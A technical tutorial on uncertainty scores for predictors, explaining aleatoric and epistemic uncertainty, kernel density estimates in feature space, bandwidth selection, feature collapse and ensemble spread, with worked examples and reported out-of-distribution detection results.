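# Kernel density and the spread of candidate outputs as uncertainty scores, and how far to trust them out of distribution

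## What an uncertainty score for a predictor is supposed to measure

An uncertainty score is a number that indicates how far to trust a single prediction. A predictor is a model fitted to data that maps an input $x$ to an output or to a probability distribution over outputs. It returns an answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and often nothing in the answer marks it as a guess. With a usable score, a hospital can pass doubtful scans to a radiologist, and an engineer can decide which data to collect next. Two measures that take little compute are common in such scores: how dense the training data are near the input, and how widely a set of plausible outputs for that input is spread.

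### Two kinds of doubt

A machine sorts two varieties of bean, A and B, by weight alone. The varieties are equally common. A beans average 4 g and B beans 6 g, both with a standard deviation of 1 g, so their weights overlap heavily. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, fitted to a few thousand labelled beans will give odds of roughly $e^{2(x-5)}$ to one that a bean weighing $x$ grams is B rather than A.

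The formula gives a 5 g bean even odds, which is correct because half of all 5 g beans are A and half are B. A million more labelled beans would not change that. For an object that weighs 15 g, the formula gives odds of about 485 million to one in favour of B. But 15 g is nine standard deviations above the average B bean, and no training bean weighed close to that. The odds therefore depend entirely on the assumption that the pattern between about 1 g and 9 g continues beyond that range. The object could be an enormous B bean, but it could also be a third variety or a pebble.

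The doubt about the 5 g bean is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the output that would remain even if we knew the true relation between input and output. The doubt about the 15 g object is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing that relation. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Someone who speaks no Swahili may think "kichwa" is as likely to mean head as tail, just as with the coin, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove that doubt.

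Labelled examples of heavy objects would help with the 15 g case, but for the 5 g bean the sorter needs another measurement, such as colour. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a feature can separate overlapping classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. It also makes the model harder to fit and increases the amount of data it needs, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Both quantities therefore depend on what the predictor receives as input and are not properties of the bean itself.

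### Splitting the error at a point

The same distinction has a mathematical form. The error of a predictor $f$ at an input $x$ is its expected loss there,

$$R(f,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y,f(x))\mid X=x\right],$$

where $Y$ is the true output and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Write $f^*$ for the predictor with the lowest possible error at every input (statisticians call it the Bayes predictor). Then

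$$R(f,x)=\underbrace{R(f^*,x)}_{\text{lowest achievable error}}+\underbrace{R(f,x)-R(f^*,x)}_{\text{excess risk}}.$$

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain et al., 2021) treats the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov et al., 2022) does the same for classifiers.

Suppose the true output at $x$ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and a predictor outputs 13. Its expected squared error is $2^2+(13-10)^2=13$. No predictor can get below 4, and the remaining 9 comes from the gap between this predictor's output and the mean.

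For classifiers, excess risk depends on the choice of penalty. Suppose 70% of cases at $x$ belong to class B. The best answer is B, which is wrong 30% of the time. A predictor that answers A is wrong 70% of the time, so if the penalty counts mistakes, its excess risk is 0.4. A predictor that answers B has no excess risk, even if it reports a 99% probability for B. Under log loss, which penalises the reported probability, the 99% prediction has an excess risk of 0.78 above a floor of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A score can therefore do well when checked against mistakes even though the predicted probabilities are badly overconfident.

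Excess risk has two sources. The first is that training data and fitting time are finite. The second is that the family of models may not contain the right one, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Lahlou and colleagues argue that the usual measures of disagreement between models pick up the first source and miss the second, because with enough data all the straight lines converge on the same wrong answer. Some authors would call the remaining error aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it as long as the model stays a line. In the split above it counts as excess risk, since $f^*$ can be any function.

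Excess risk cannot be measured directly on a deployed predictor, because the true relation between inputs and outcomes is unknown and a given input usually has at most one observed outcome, often none. Kernel density and the spread of candidate outputs are proxies for excess risk.

### In and out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, such as another bean from the harvest the model was trained on. An input from any other distribution is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

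Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Kotelevskii and colleagues observe that the best possible rule remains the best under such a shift, but the fitted approximation to it may be arbitrarily bad wherever training points are scarce. The shift leaves the error at each point unchanged but moves inputs into regions where the excess risk was already high.

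Under semantic shift, the correct output for some inputs is not among those the predictor can give. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the example of a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle category, and the pebble in the bean sorter is another. A and B are both wrong for the pebble, so every predictor restricted to those two answers has an error of 1. The lowest achievable error is therefore also 1, and the excess risk is zero. Taken literally, the error split would make all the uncertainty about the pebble aleatoric, which is absurd. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by treating aleatoric uncertainty as meaningful only in-distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction for new classes.

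Usage varies between authors. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), for instance, counts the arrival of new classes as a form of covariate shift. "OOD" describes where an input came from, which may not be apparent from the input itself. If a supplier removes all the light beans before delivery, a 6 g bean from that delivery is OOD by definition, even though it looks like many of the training beans.

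### Density and spread

A density score measures how unfamiliar an input is. It rises as the estimated density of the training data around that input falls. The usual estimate is a kernel density estimate, which sums bump-shaped functions, one centred on each training point.

Spread measures how much the plausible outputs for one input differ. These outputs, called the candidate set, may be predictions from several separately trained models (an ensemble) or several samples from one model. The measure may be variance, entropy or mutual information.

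The bean sorter shows why neither is enough alone. The clusters overlap so much that 5 g is the most common weight in the training data, so an uncertainty score based on density is lowest where the classifier makes the most mistakes. Spread between models can instead be too low far from the training data. If we refit the logistic regression on ten fresh samples of beans, all ten versions will classify the 15 g object as a B with near certainty.

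Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The entropy of a network's predicted probabilities separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but for clothing it could take almost any value. The density of the training data in feature space (the space of a network's internal activations) separated digits from clothing if that space was suitably regularised, but it did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones.

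Together the two measures give four cases.

| | Candidate outputs agree | Candidate outputs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The answer is probably as good as the predictor gets, apart from errors that all candidates share | The input is probably ambiguous, and more data of the same kind may not help |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Agreement is weak evidence, because the candidates may extrapolate in the same wrong way | The data do not settle the answer, so abstain or collect data here |

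The candidate outputs agree for an 8 g bean, which is familiar enough. They also agree for the unfamiliar 15 g object, which is worrying because a score based on spread alone would not flag it as uncertain. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, describe the same failure in ensembles, where every member extrapolates confidently and incorrectly, and conclude that the plausibility of the input needs a separate measure.

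Disagreement on a familiar input is harder to interpret. If ten models all give a 50% chance of B, the models agree, but outputs sampled from any one of them differ. This suggests real overlap between the classes. If five models give 1% and five give 99%, the training procedure has not determined the answer, even though data are plentiful. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a spread computed only from the average cannot distinguish them.

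### Judging a score by its ranking

Most published comparisons of uncertainty scores report an AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The positive cases may be wrong predictions or out-of-distribution inputs, and a score can be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other.

Suppose a predictor answers ten questions and gets three wrong. An uncertainty score ranks the answers from 1 (least uncertain) to 10 (most uncertain), and the wrong ones are at ranks 6, 9 and 10. There are $3\times 7=21$ ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at rank 6 is scored as more uncertain than five of the seven right answers, and the other two are scored as more uncertain than all seven. The wrong answer is therefore the more uncertain one in 19 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC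 of 0.90.

Selective prediction uses the ranking to decide when the predictor abstains, starting with the inputs that have the highest scores. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the result by coverage, the share of inputs that still get an answer, and selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. In the example, the predictor is wrong 30% of the time at full coverage. If it abstains on the two most uncertain questions, one of the remaining eight answers is wrong.

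A second score might place the same three mistakes at ranks 7, 8 and 10. It also gets 19 of the 21 pairs right, so its AUROC is the same, but its selective risk is different.

| Coverage | Selective risk, mistakes at ranks 6, 9, 10 | Selective risk, mistakes at ranks 7, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 0% |

The first score is better if the predictor can abstain on a fifth of the questions, and the second is better if it can abstain on two fifths. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the general point that a higher AUROC does not necessarily bring better accuracy across levels of coverage.

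An AUROC for OOD detection also depends on the choice of OOD inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Using the same network and density score in both tests, they got an AUROC of 0.979 when the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers, but 0.913 when they came from CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects and animals in the same format.

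### What "epistemic" refers to

Authors agree on the rough idea of epistemic uncertainty but define the quantity differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use a small example in *Position* to show how far apart the definitions are. A learner has to estimate the chance that the outcome at some input is 1, and it has ruled out all but two models. One model puts the chance at 0 and the other at 1.

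If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum in this example, because the two models contradict each other completely. If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to its minimum, since only two remain out of a continuum. Other papers define it as low density of the training data, often in feature space. Under that definition, we can't tell how high it is here without knowing how many training points lie near the input compared with elsewhere.

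Excess risk belongs to another family of definitions, in which epistemic uncertainty is what remains after removing the aleatoric part. Aldomà and colleagues would exclude input density from epistemic uncertainty and call it domain uncertainty. Many texts add that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes, but Young (2026) disputes this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

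Anyone who publishes an "epistemic" score therefore has to say which of these quantities it estimates. A kernel density score estimates unfamiliarity, and the mutual information of an ensemble estimates disagreement. Either may track excess risk on a given task, but someone has to check whether it does by comparing it with actual errors on inputs like those the predictor will receive.

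## Estimating how familiar an input is

A kernel density score measures how much training data lies near an input. It needs the training inputs but not their labels, and you can add one to an existing predictor. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the space in which to measure distance. With a few numeric inputs, this can be the inputs themselves, rescaled so that no variable dominates because of its units. For images and text it is usually the feature space of a trained network.
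2. Choose the kernel, the shape of the bump that sits on each training point.
3. Choose the bandwidth $h$, the width of the bumps.
4. Choose how many neighbours to sum over. Distant training points contribute almost nothing.
5. Normalise the sum and take its negative logarithm, so that the score rises as the density falls.

The choice of kernel matters far less than the bandwidth and the space in which distances are measured. Kotelevskii and colleagues recommend a Gaussian as the default because the common kernels all fall off quickly with distance.

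### A density estimate by hand

For $N$ training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with $d$ coordinates each, the kernel density estimate (KDE) at an input $x$ is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{Nh^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),\qquad K(u)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\,e^{-\|u\|^2/2}.$$

Suppose the bean sorter has seen only five beans, weighing 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 g. Two new beans arrive, one of 4.5 g and one of 9.2 g. Which is more familiar?

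At $h=0.2$, the 9.2 g bean is one bandwidth away from the 9 g training bean, whose bump contributes $e^{-0.5}=0.607$. The other bumps are too far away to matter. The 4.5 g bean is 2.5 bandwidths from both the 4 g and the 5 g bean, and each of those contributes only $e^{-3.125}=0.044$. At $h=1$, the 9.2 g bean still has one close neighbour and a sum of 0.986, but all four lighter beans contribute to the sum at 4.5 g, which is $2e^{-0.125}+2e^{-1.125}=2.414$. Dividing each sum by $Nh\sqrt{2\pi}$ gives the density.

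| | $h=0.2$ | $h=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density at 4.5 g | 0.035 | 0.193 |
| Density at 9.2 g | 0.242 | 0.079 |

Changing the bandwidth $h$ reverses the ranking, although the data are the same. As $h$ shrinks towards zero, the ranking depends only on the distance to the nearest training point, which is 0.2 g for the heavy bean and 0.5 g for the light one. As $h$ grows very large, the ranking depends only on the distance to the mean of the training data (5.4 g), and the light bean is much closer to it. Choosing a bandwidth therefore means choosing a point between these two notions of familiarity.

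### Choosing the bandwidth

The quickest option is a rule of thumb. Silverman's rule, the best known, sets

$$h=0.9\,\min\!\left(s,\frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.34}\right)N^{-1/5}$$

in one dimension, where $s$ is the standard deviation and IQR is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the data. For the five beans it gives 0.97. The rule suits data that form a single, roughly bell-shaped cluster. When there are several clusters, it tends to blur them together and fill the gaps between them with density that isn't there.

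Likelihood cross-validation makes no such assumption about shape. It picks the $h$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat p_{-i}(x_i),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}$ is the estimate built from all the training points except $x_i$. Leaving the point out is essential, because otherwise the best bandwidth would be zero, with an infinitely tall spike on every training point. For the five beans the sum is −164.6 at $h=0.2$, −16.0 at $h=1$ and −12.5 at $h=2$. Most of the improvement at each step comes from the 9 g bean, which has no close neighbours. A few isolated points can therefore push the bandwidth up for the whole dataset, which is awkward if the purpose of the score is to notice isolated points.

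Kotelevskii and colleagues instead tune the bandwidth for classification accuracy. They build a kernel classifier that scores each class by its training points' share of the total kernel weight, and they choose the bandwidth with the highest cross-validation accuracy. They acknowledge that this assumes a bandwidth good for classifying in-distribution inputs will also be good for detecting OOD ones, and report that it works well in practice.

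A bandwidth chosen for classification accuracy won't necessarily give a good density score. If the four lighter training beans are variety A and the 9 g bean is variety B, the kernel classifier labels the 4.5 g bean A and the 9.2 g bean B at both bandwidths in the table, but which bean counts as unfamiliar depends on the bandwidth. Classification depends on the ratio between the classes' kernel sums, while the density score depends on their total, so accuracy on familiar inputs gives little information about how quickly that total should fall with distance from the training points.

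### Neighbours and normalisation

On a subsample of 75,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Kotelevskii and colleagues found that about 20 neighbours gave close to the best results, both for accuracy and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. An approximate nearest-neighbour index finds those 20 without scanning the whole training set. Fitting their method to ImageNet took 28 minutes, including the parameter search, compared with 49 hours to train the network. Stopping at 20 neighbours is safe only if training points further away add almost nothing to the density estimate. With a wide bandwidth, those points still contribute, mostly in crowded regions, so leaving them out makes common inputs hard to tell apart.

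For a fixed bandwidth, the divisor in the formula is the same for every input, so it affects neither the ranking nor the AUROC. It does matter when comparing bandwidths by likelihood, or when a formula combines the density with some other quantity. With many features the calculation should stay in logarithms:

$$\log\hat p(x)=\log\sum_{i}e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}-\log N-d\log h-\frac d2\log 2\pi.$$

With 640 features and $h=0.35$, $h^d$ is about $10^{-292}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Kotelevskii and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel without the factor of ½ in the exponent, so a bandwidth of 1 in their formula corresponds to 0.71 here.

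### Why kernels struggle in many dimensions

A kernel estimate needs training points within about a bandwidth $h$ of the query, and $Nh^d$ indicates roughly how many there are. The consistency theorem of Kotelevskii and colleagues therefore requires $h$ to shrink towards zero while $Nh^d$ grows without limit. This is easy when the dimension $d$ is 1 but nearly impossible when $d$ is in the hundreds.

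If a million points are spread evenly over a unit cube, a window with sides of 0.1 holds on average 100,000 points in one dimension, 1 point in six dimensions, and 0.0001 points in ten. To hold just 1% of the points in 640 dimensions, the window has to span 99.3% of every axis, which is too wide to pick out only nearby points.

Distances between points also become nearly equal in high dimensions. If 640 features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are about 35.8 apart, give or take 1. With a Gaussian kernel and $h=1$, a training point at distance 34.8 gets about $2\times10^{15}$ times the weight of one at 35.8. The nearest training point therefore contributes almost all of the sum, and the density estimate depends essentially on the distance to that point alone.

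Real features are easier to model because they don't vary independently. In initial experiments on an image classifier, Ray (2026, *Don't Collapse Your Features*) found that a single direction held 54.9% of the variance. It therefore often helps to project the features onto their main directions of variation before estimating a density. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020, *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*) did this with principal component analysis, although they note that for convolutional networks the projection loses some of the structure in the features.

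### From raw inputs to features

Raw inputs are good enough for small problems. Ma, Colburn and Principe (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Method for Uncertainty Quantification and OOD Detection*, estimated densities on both raw inputs and network features. The two gave comparable results on two-dimensional toy data. With CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar inputs and house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs, raw inputs did much worse than features, as expected when each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

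Density over raw inputs has another problem besides dimension. Postels and colleagues point out that it is independent of the predictor and reflects every detail of the input, including details irrelevant to the task. An unusual background could give a photograph a low density even if the classifier handles it well. A trained network discards much of the irrelevant detail, so density in its feature space more closely reflects what the predictor depends on.

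But what the network discards may include the very thing that makes an input foreign.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to the same features. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates it with a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is given a picture of a mouse. In the middle layers, the mouse's features still differ from those of cats. By the last layer before the output, the difference is gone, and the network classifies the mouse as a cat. A density estimate on that last layer would rate the mouse as a typical cat, and a better density estimator wouldn't help, because the features no longer contain the information needed to tell them apart.

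The usual remedy is to train the network so that it roughly preserves distances. For a feature extractor $f$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the aim is

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

with $L_1>0$. The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

Residual connections and spectral normalisation together can provide both bounds. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

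$$(1-c)\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\|x-x'\|.$$

Spectral normalisation limits $c$ by capping the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. On its own, it provides only the upper bound, which even a layer that sends every input to zero satisfies. The residual connection provides the lower bound.

The guarantee is weak. With $c=0.5$ and ten blocks, it still allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 1,000. In practice the cap is often too loose for the argument to apply, because the lower bound is negative once $c$ exceeds 1. The software library *probly* (2026), for example, sets the cap at 6.0 in its version of a related method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes the resulting features as "approximately distance-preserving", but only experiments can show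 how good the approximation is.

Those experiments show modest gains for networks that already have residual connections. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained the residual network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with and without spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of their score from 0.868 to 0.897 with house numbers as the OOD inputs, and by a little over 0.01 on two other OOD sets. With three training runs per setting, gains of 0.01 are within the noise. Jimenez and Katzfuss tested a smaller residual network on telling digits from clothing and got 0.99 with or without spectral normalisation. However, they found that the entropy of the predictions separated clear digits from ambiguous ones less well with it (0.84, against 0.97 without).

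The gain was larger on tabular data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on white wines and tested how well they flagged red ones. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of two methods that compute uncertainty from the last layer's features, one from 0.933 to 0.982 and the other from 0.950 to 0.976.

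Some training methods instead pack each class tightly together. Ray tested one of them, CenterLoss, which penalises features for lying far from the mean of their class. Average AUROC over three OOD sets was lower with the penalty (0.937) than without it (0.948), as the collapse argument predicts, although accuracy was slightly higher. Each figure comes from a single run, and five runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the gap of 0.012 may be partly luck.

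### Which layer to use

One can avoid retraining the network by taking features from a layer before collapse occurs. Early layers keep more information about the input, but they describe edges and textures more than objects. Postels and colleagues measured how layer depth affects a density score by fitting a mixture of five Gaussians per class at several depths of a residual network. Their AUROCs are below.

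| Trained on | OOD inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 |

The AUROC of 0.029 in the last row means that in 97% of pairs, the house number scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test image. Generative models of raw images have the same problem, and Postels and colleagues suggest that shallow layers inherit it. Early layers also failed to detect the rotation, presumably because a rotated digit still consists of ordinary edges. Yet they worked best for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on house numbers. Anyone who had run only that test would have picked layer 1, which scores 0.042 on the reverse test.

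Jimenez and Katzfuss propose a rule for choosing a layer that needs no OOD data. At each layer they compute the share of the total feature variance that lies within classes, and treat the layer as collapsed if the share is below 0.2. They also measure how accurately the nearest class mean predicts an input's class. The rule selects the most accurate layer that has not collapsed. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the final layer, but the ordinary network also had intermediate layers that were accurate and had not collapsed. The rule helped most with VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, where using the selected layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0 for telling digits from clothing. This is an easy test, though, and the cut-off of 0.2 is a convention.

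Other recent results on the choice of layer conflict. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) built on an energy score, which is normally computed from a network's raw class scores, and found that several intermediate layers beat the output layer. Early layers looked especially useful under covariate shift, but the best layer depended on the shift. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) scored inputs by the confidence of a prediction made from each layer and found that any single intermediate layer gave at best small and inconsistent gains over the last. Combining layers did help with CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. Neither paper used a density, so their results are only indirect evidence here.

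Ray used a distance score on joined features from an early and a late stage of the network. The average AUROC was 0.937 or 0.948, depending on the training loss, compared with 0.927 for the late stage alone. The final score came from a small network trained partly on house numbers, which were also one of the three test sets, so these figures somewhat overstate the method's performance.

The layer just before the output is a reasonable default. Adding an earlier layer makes sense if the expected shift affects texture or image quality, but an early layer alone is risky.

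### Gaussians, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

KDE has three common rivals, all of which work on the same features.

A density model with **one Gaussian per class** uses the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of the training features $z$ in each class $c$. The density is $q(z)=\sum_c\pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. This method has no bandwidth to choose and doesn't need the training data after fitting, but it assumes that each class forms a single elliptical cluster.

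**Mahalanobis distance.** This score uses one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes and takes the distance to the closest class mean:

$$M(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance makes distance relative to the spread of the data. If features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a point 5 units from the mean scores 25 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second.

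**Nearest-neighbour distance.** The score is the distance $r_k$ from the input to its $k$-th nearest training point. With $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions, this distance gives the density estimate $\hat p\approx k/(N v_d r_k^d)$, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The estimate in effect uses a narrow bandwidth where data are plentiful and a wide one where they are sparse.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes a lot of data. With 640 features, each matrix has 205,120 distinct entries, and if a class has fewer examples than features, its matrix has no inverse unless one adds a small constant to the diagonal. Even so, Mukhoti and colleagues found that using a separate covariance for each class detected OOD images better than using a shared one in every comparison except those with house numbers as the OOD set.

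Ray compared Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance on the same network, trained on CIFAR-10, and got average AUROCs of 0.679 and 0.897 respectively. The gap isn't decisive, because Ray's best method also uses Mahalanobis distance, computed after scaling every feature vector to length 1. The low score may be due more to a badly behaved covariance matrix than to the distance itself. But the best method also adds an early layer and a trained scoring network, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rescaling contributes.

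Whether kernels or Gaussians work better depends on the dataset. Kotelevskii and colleagues tried both in Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification, their method for combining density with label noise. On CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the OOD set, Gaussians scored 0.897 and a Gaussian kernel 0.844, even though each class had only 500 training images and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. On ImageNet, the kernel estimate was better. With it, their method scored 0.824 on ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes that ImageNet lacks, against 0.741 for a competing method that fits one Gaussian per class. They suspect that ImageNet classes have more irregular shapes than a single Gaussian can describe. On text classification with as little as 1% of the training data, the competing Gaussian method sometimes did worse than the network's own confidence, while theirs still performed well.

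The wine experiment exposes a blind spot in all these scores. On the full data, Mahalanobis distance alone separated red wines from white with an AUROC of 0.982. Wizgall and colleagues then kept only a subset in which red and white wines were equally far from the white training data. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.537 by design, but the mean distance to the ten nearest neighbours also reached only 0.567. A classifier trained on labelled red and white wines indicated that about 0.954 was achievable. The remaining differences lay in unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as low sulphur dioxide with higher acidity. The subset had only 134 wines of each colour and this is a single dataset, but the same blind spot is plausible for any score that reduces an input to its distance from the training data.

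### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The best-known score of this family is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which Mukhoti and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a deliberately simple baseline. It tested whether well-regularised features were enough without the changes that earlier single-network methods had made to the output layer and training procedure. The method trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, passes the training set through it once, and fits one Gaussian per class to the features from the last convolutional layer. At test time, a low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty.

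A first check used networks trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of a set of handwritten digits. The density of test digits rose as the training set grew, as it should if low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the predictions stayed roughly the same.

The main experiment used Wide-ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 640 features, trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs below are averages over 25 runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs from 200 classes.

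| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network's prediction | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of average prediction | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Density matched an ensemble with about a fifth of the training. On ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a ResNet-50 reached 0.713 with density, compared with 0.624 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which had neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, density reached 0.543 and the ensemble 0.606. The method therefore depends on the network as much as on the density estimator, and a team that adds Gaussians to its existing network should not expect to match the results in the table.

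### The information potential field

Ma and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a kernel estimate in 2025. They call it an information potential field, by analogy with gravity, because each training point contributes to a field that is strongest near the data. The formula is

$$\psi(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

which is the KDE from the start of this section without its constant factor. The sum runs over all training points regardless of class, and the network again uses spectral normalisation.

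The method's advantage is easiest to see on toy data. Ma and colleagues trained a small residual network on three intertwined spirals, each a class of 1,200 points. One Gaussian per class fits a spiral badly because it also covers the empty space between the arms, while the kernel estimate followed the arms closely. The kernel estimate also marked the gap between two interlocking half-moons as unfamiliar more clearly than Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did. These results are shown only as pictures, without a numerical score.

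The case for the kernel estimate is much weaker on images. With Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD set, it averaged an AUROC of 0.932 over five runs, compared with 0.929 for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, 0.920 for a five-network ensemble and 0.857 for the single network's own predictions. The gap of 0.003 between the first two is smaller than the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues also chose the bandwidth, 0.35, by searching between 0.01 and 1 for the value with the highest AUROC. This search requires OOD examples, which a real application may not have, and gives the kernel estimate an advantage over methods with no such setting to tune.

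The baseline is also a problem, because Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty with the same type of network and pair of datasets, 0.05 above the figure in the 2025 comparison. Their network was also more accurate, at 96.0% against 93.2%. How well the network is trained evidently matters more than the choice between kernels and Gaussians, at least on this test.

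### Choosing an estimator

No single experiment covers the whole range of data sizes and dimensions, so the following recommendations extrapolate from the results above.

| Data | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of numeric inputs, thousands of examples | KDE on the rescaled inputs | Enough points lie within reach, and the estimate can follow any shape |
| Network features, hundreds of examples or more per class, one compact cluster per class | One Gaussian per class, with a constant added to the diagonal if features outnumber examples | It has no bandwidth to tune and did better than KDE on CIFAR-100 |
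| Network features, a few dozen examples per class or fewer | Nearest-neighbour distance, or KDE after reducing the dimension | There is too little data to estimate a covariance matrix for each class |
| Network features, a very large dataset with irregular classes | KDE over about 20 neighbours, or nearest-neighbour distance | A single Gaussian would cover empty regions, as it does with the spirals |

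With hundreds of features, nearest-neighbour distance is worth computing even alongside a KDE, because it has no bandwidth to choose. If the two methods rank inputs in almost the same order, the KDE's bandwidth is probably so narrow that only the closest training point affects the density estimate.

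## Building a candidate set and measuring its spread

The spread of a candidate set is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because the same amount of spread can result from noisy labels or from ignorance, depending on where the candidates came from.

For the 5 g bean, the labels of the 20 nearest training beans will be about half A and half B, the maximum spread for two labels. But ten logistic regressions, each fitted to a fresh sample, will give the bean nearly the same probability of being A, because there are enough data to estimate that probability precisely.

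### Where the candidates come from

| Source | What differs between candidates | What the spread reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of nearby training points | Recorded outcomes, at slightly different inputs | Mostly noise, plus any real change in the relation across the neighbourhood |
| Average predictions of ensemble members | Starting weights and data order, sometimes the training data | Ignorance, as far as retraining exposes it |
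| Dropout passes through one network | Which units are switched off | Ignorance, on a scale that depends on the dropout rate |
| Samples from one generative model | The random draws | Noise and ignorance mixed |
| A fixed list of candidates to rank | The score each candidate gets | Noise and ignorance mixed, plus the length and make-up of the list |

The spread of the neighbours' labels measures noise only if the neighbours are close. The 20 training beans nearest to the 15 g object weigh roughly 8 to 10 g and are all labelled B, so the spread is zero.

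Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. If it stays on at prediction time, running the same input through one trained network 50 times gives 50 slightly different answers. The user sets the dropout rate in advance, and a higher rate usually widens the spread of these answers even when the data are the same.

When a language model alternates between two answers, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may not know the answer. Samples from a single generative model aren't enough to tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) doesn't try to separate them, because both lead to wrong answers.

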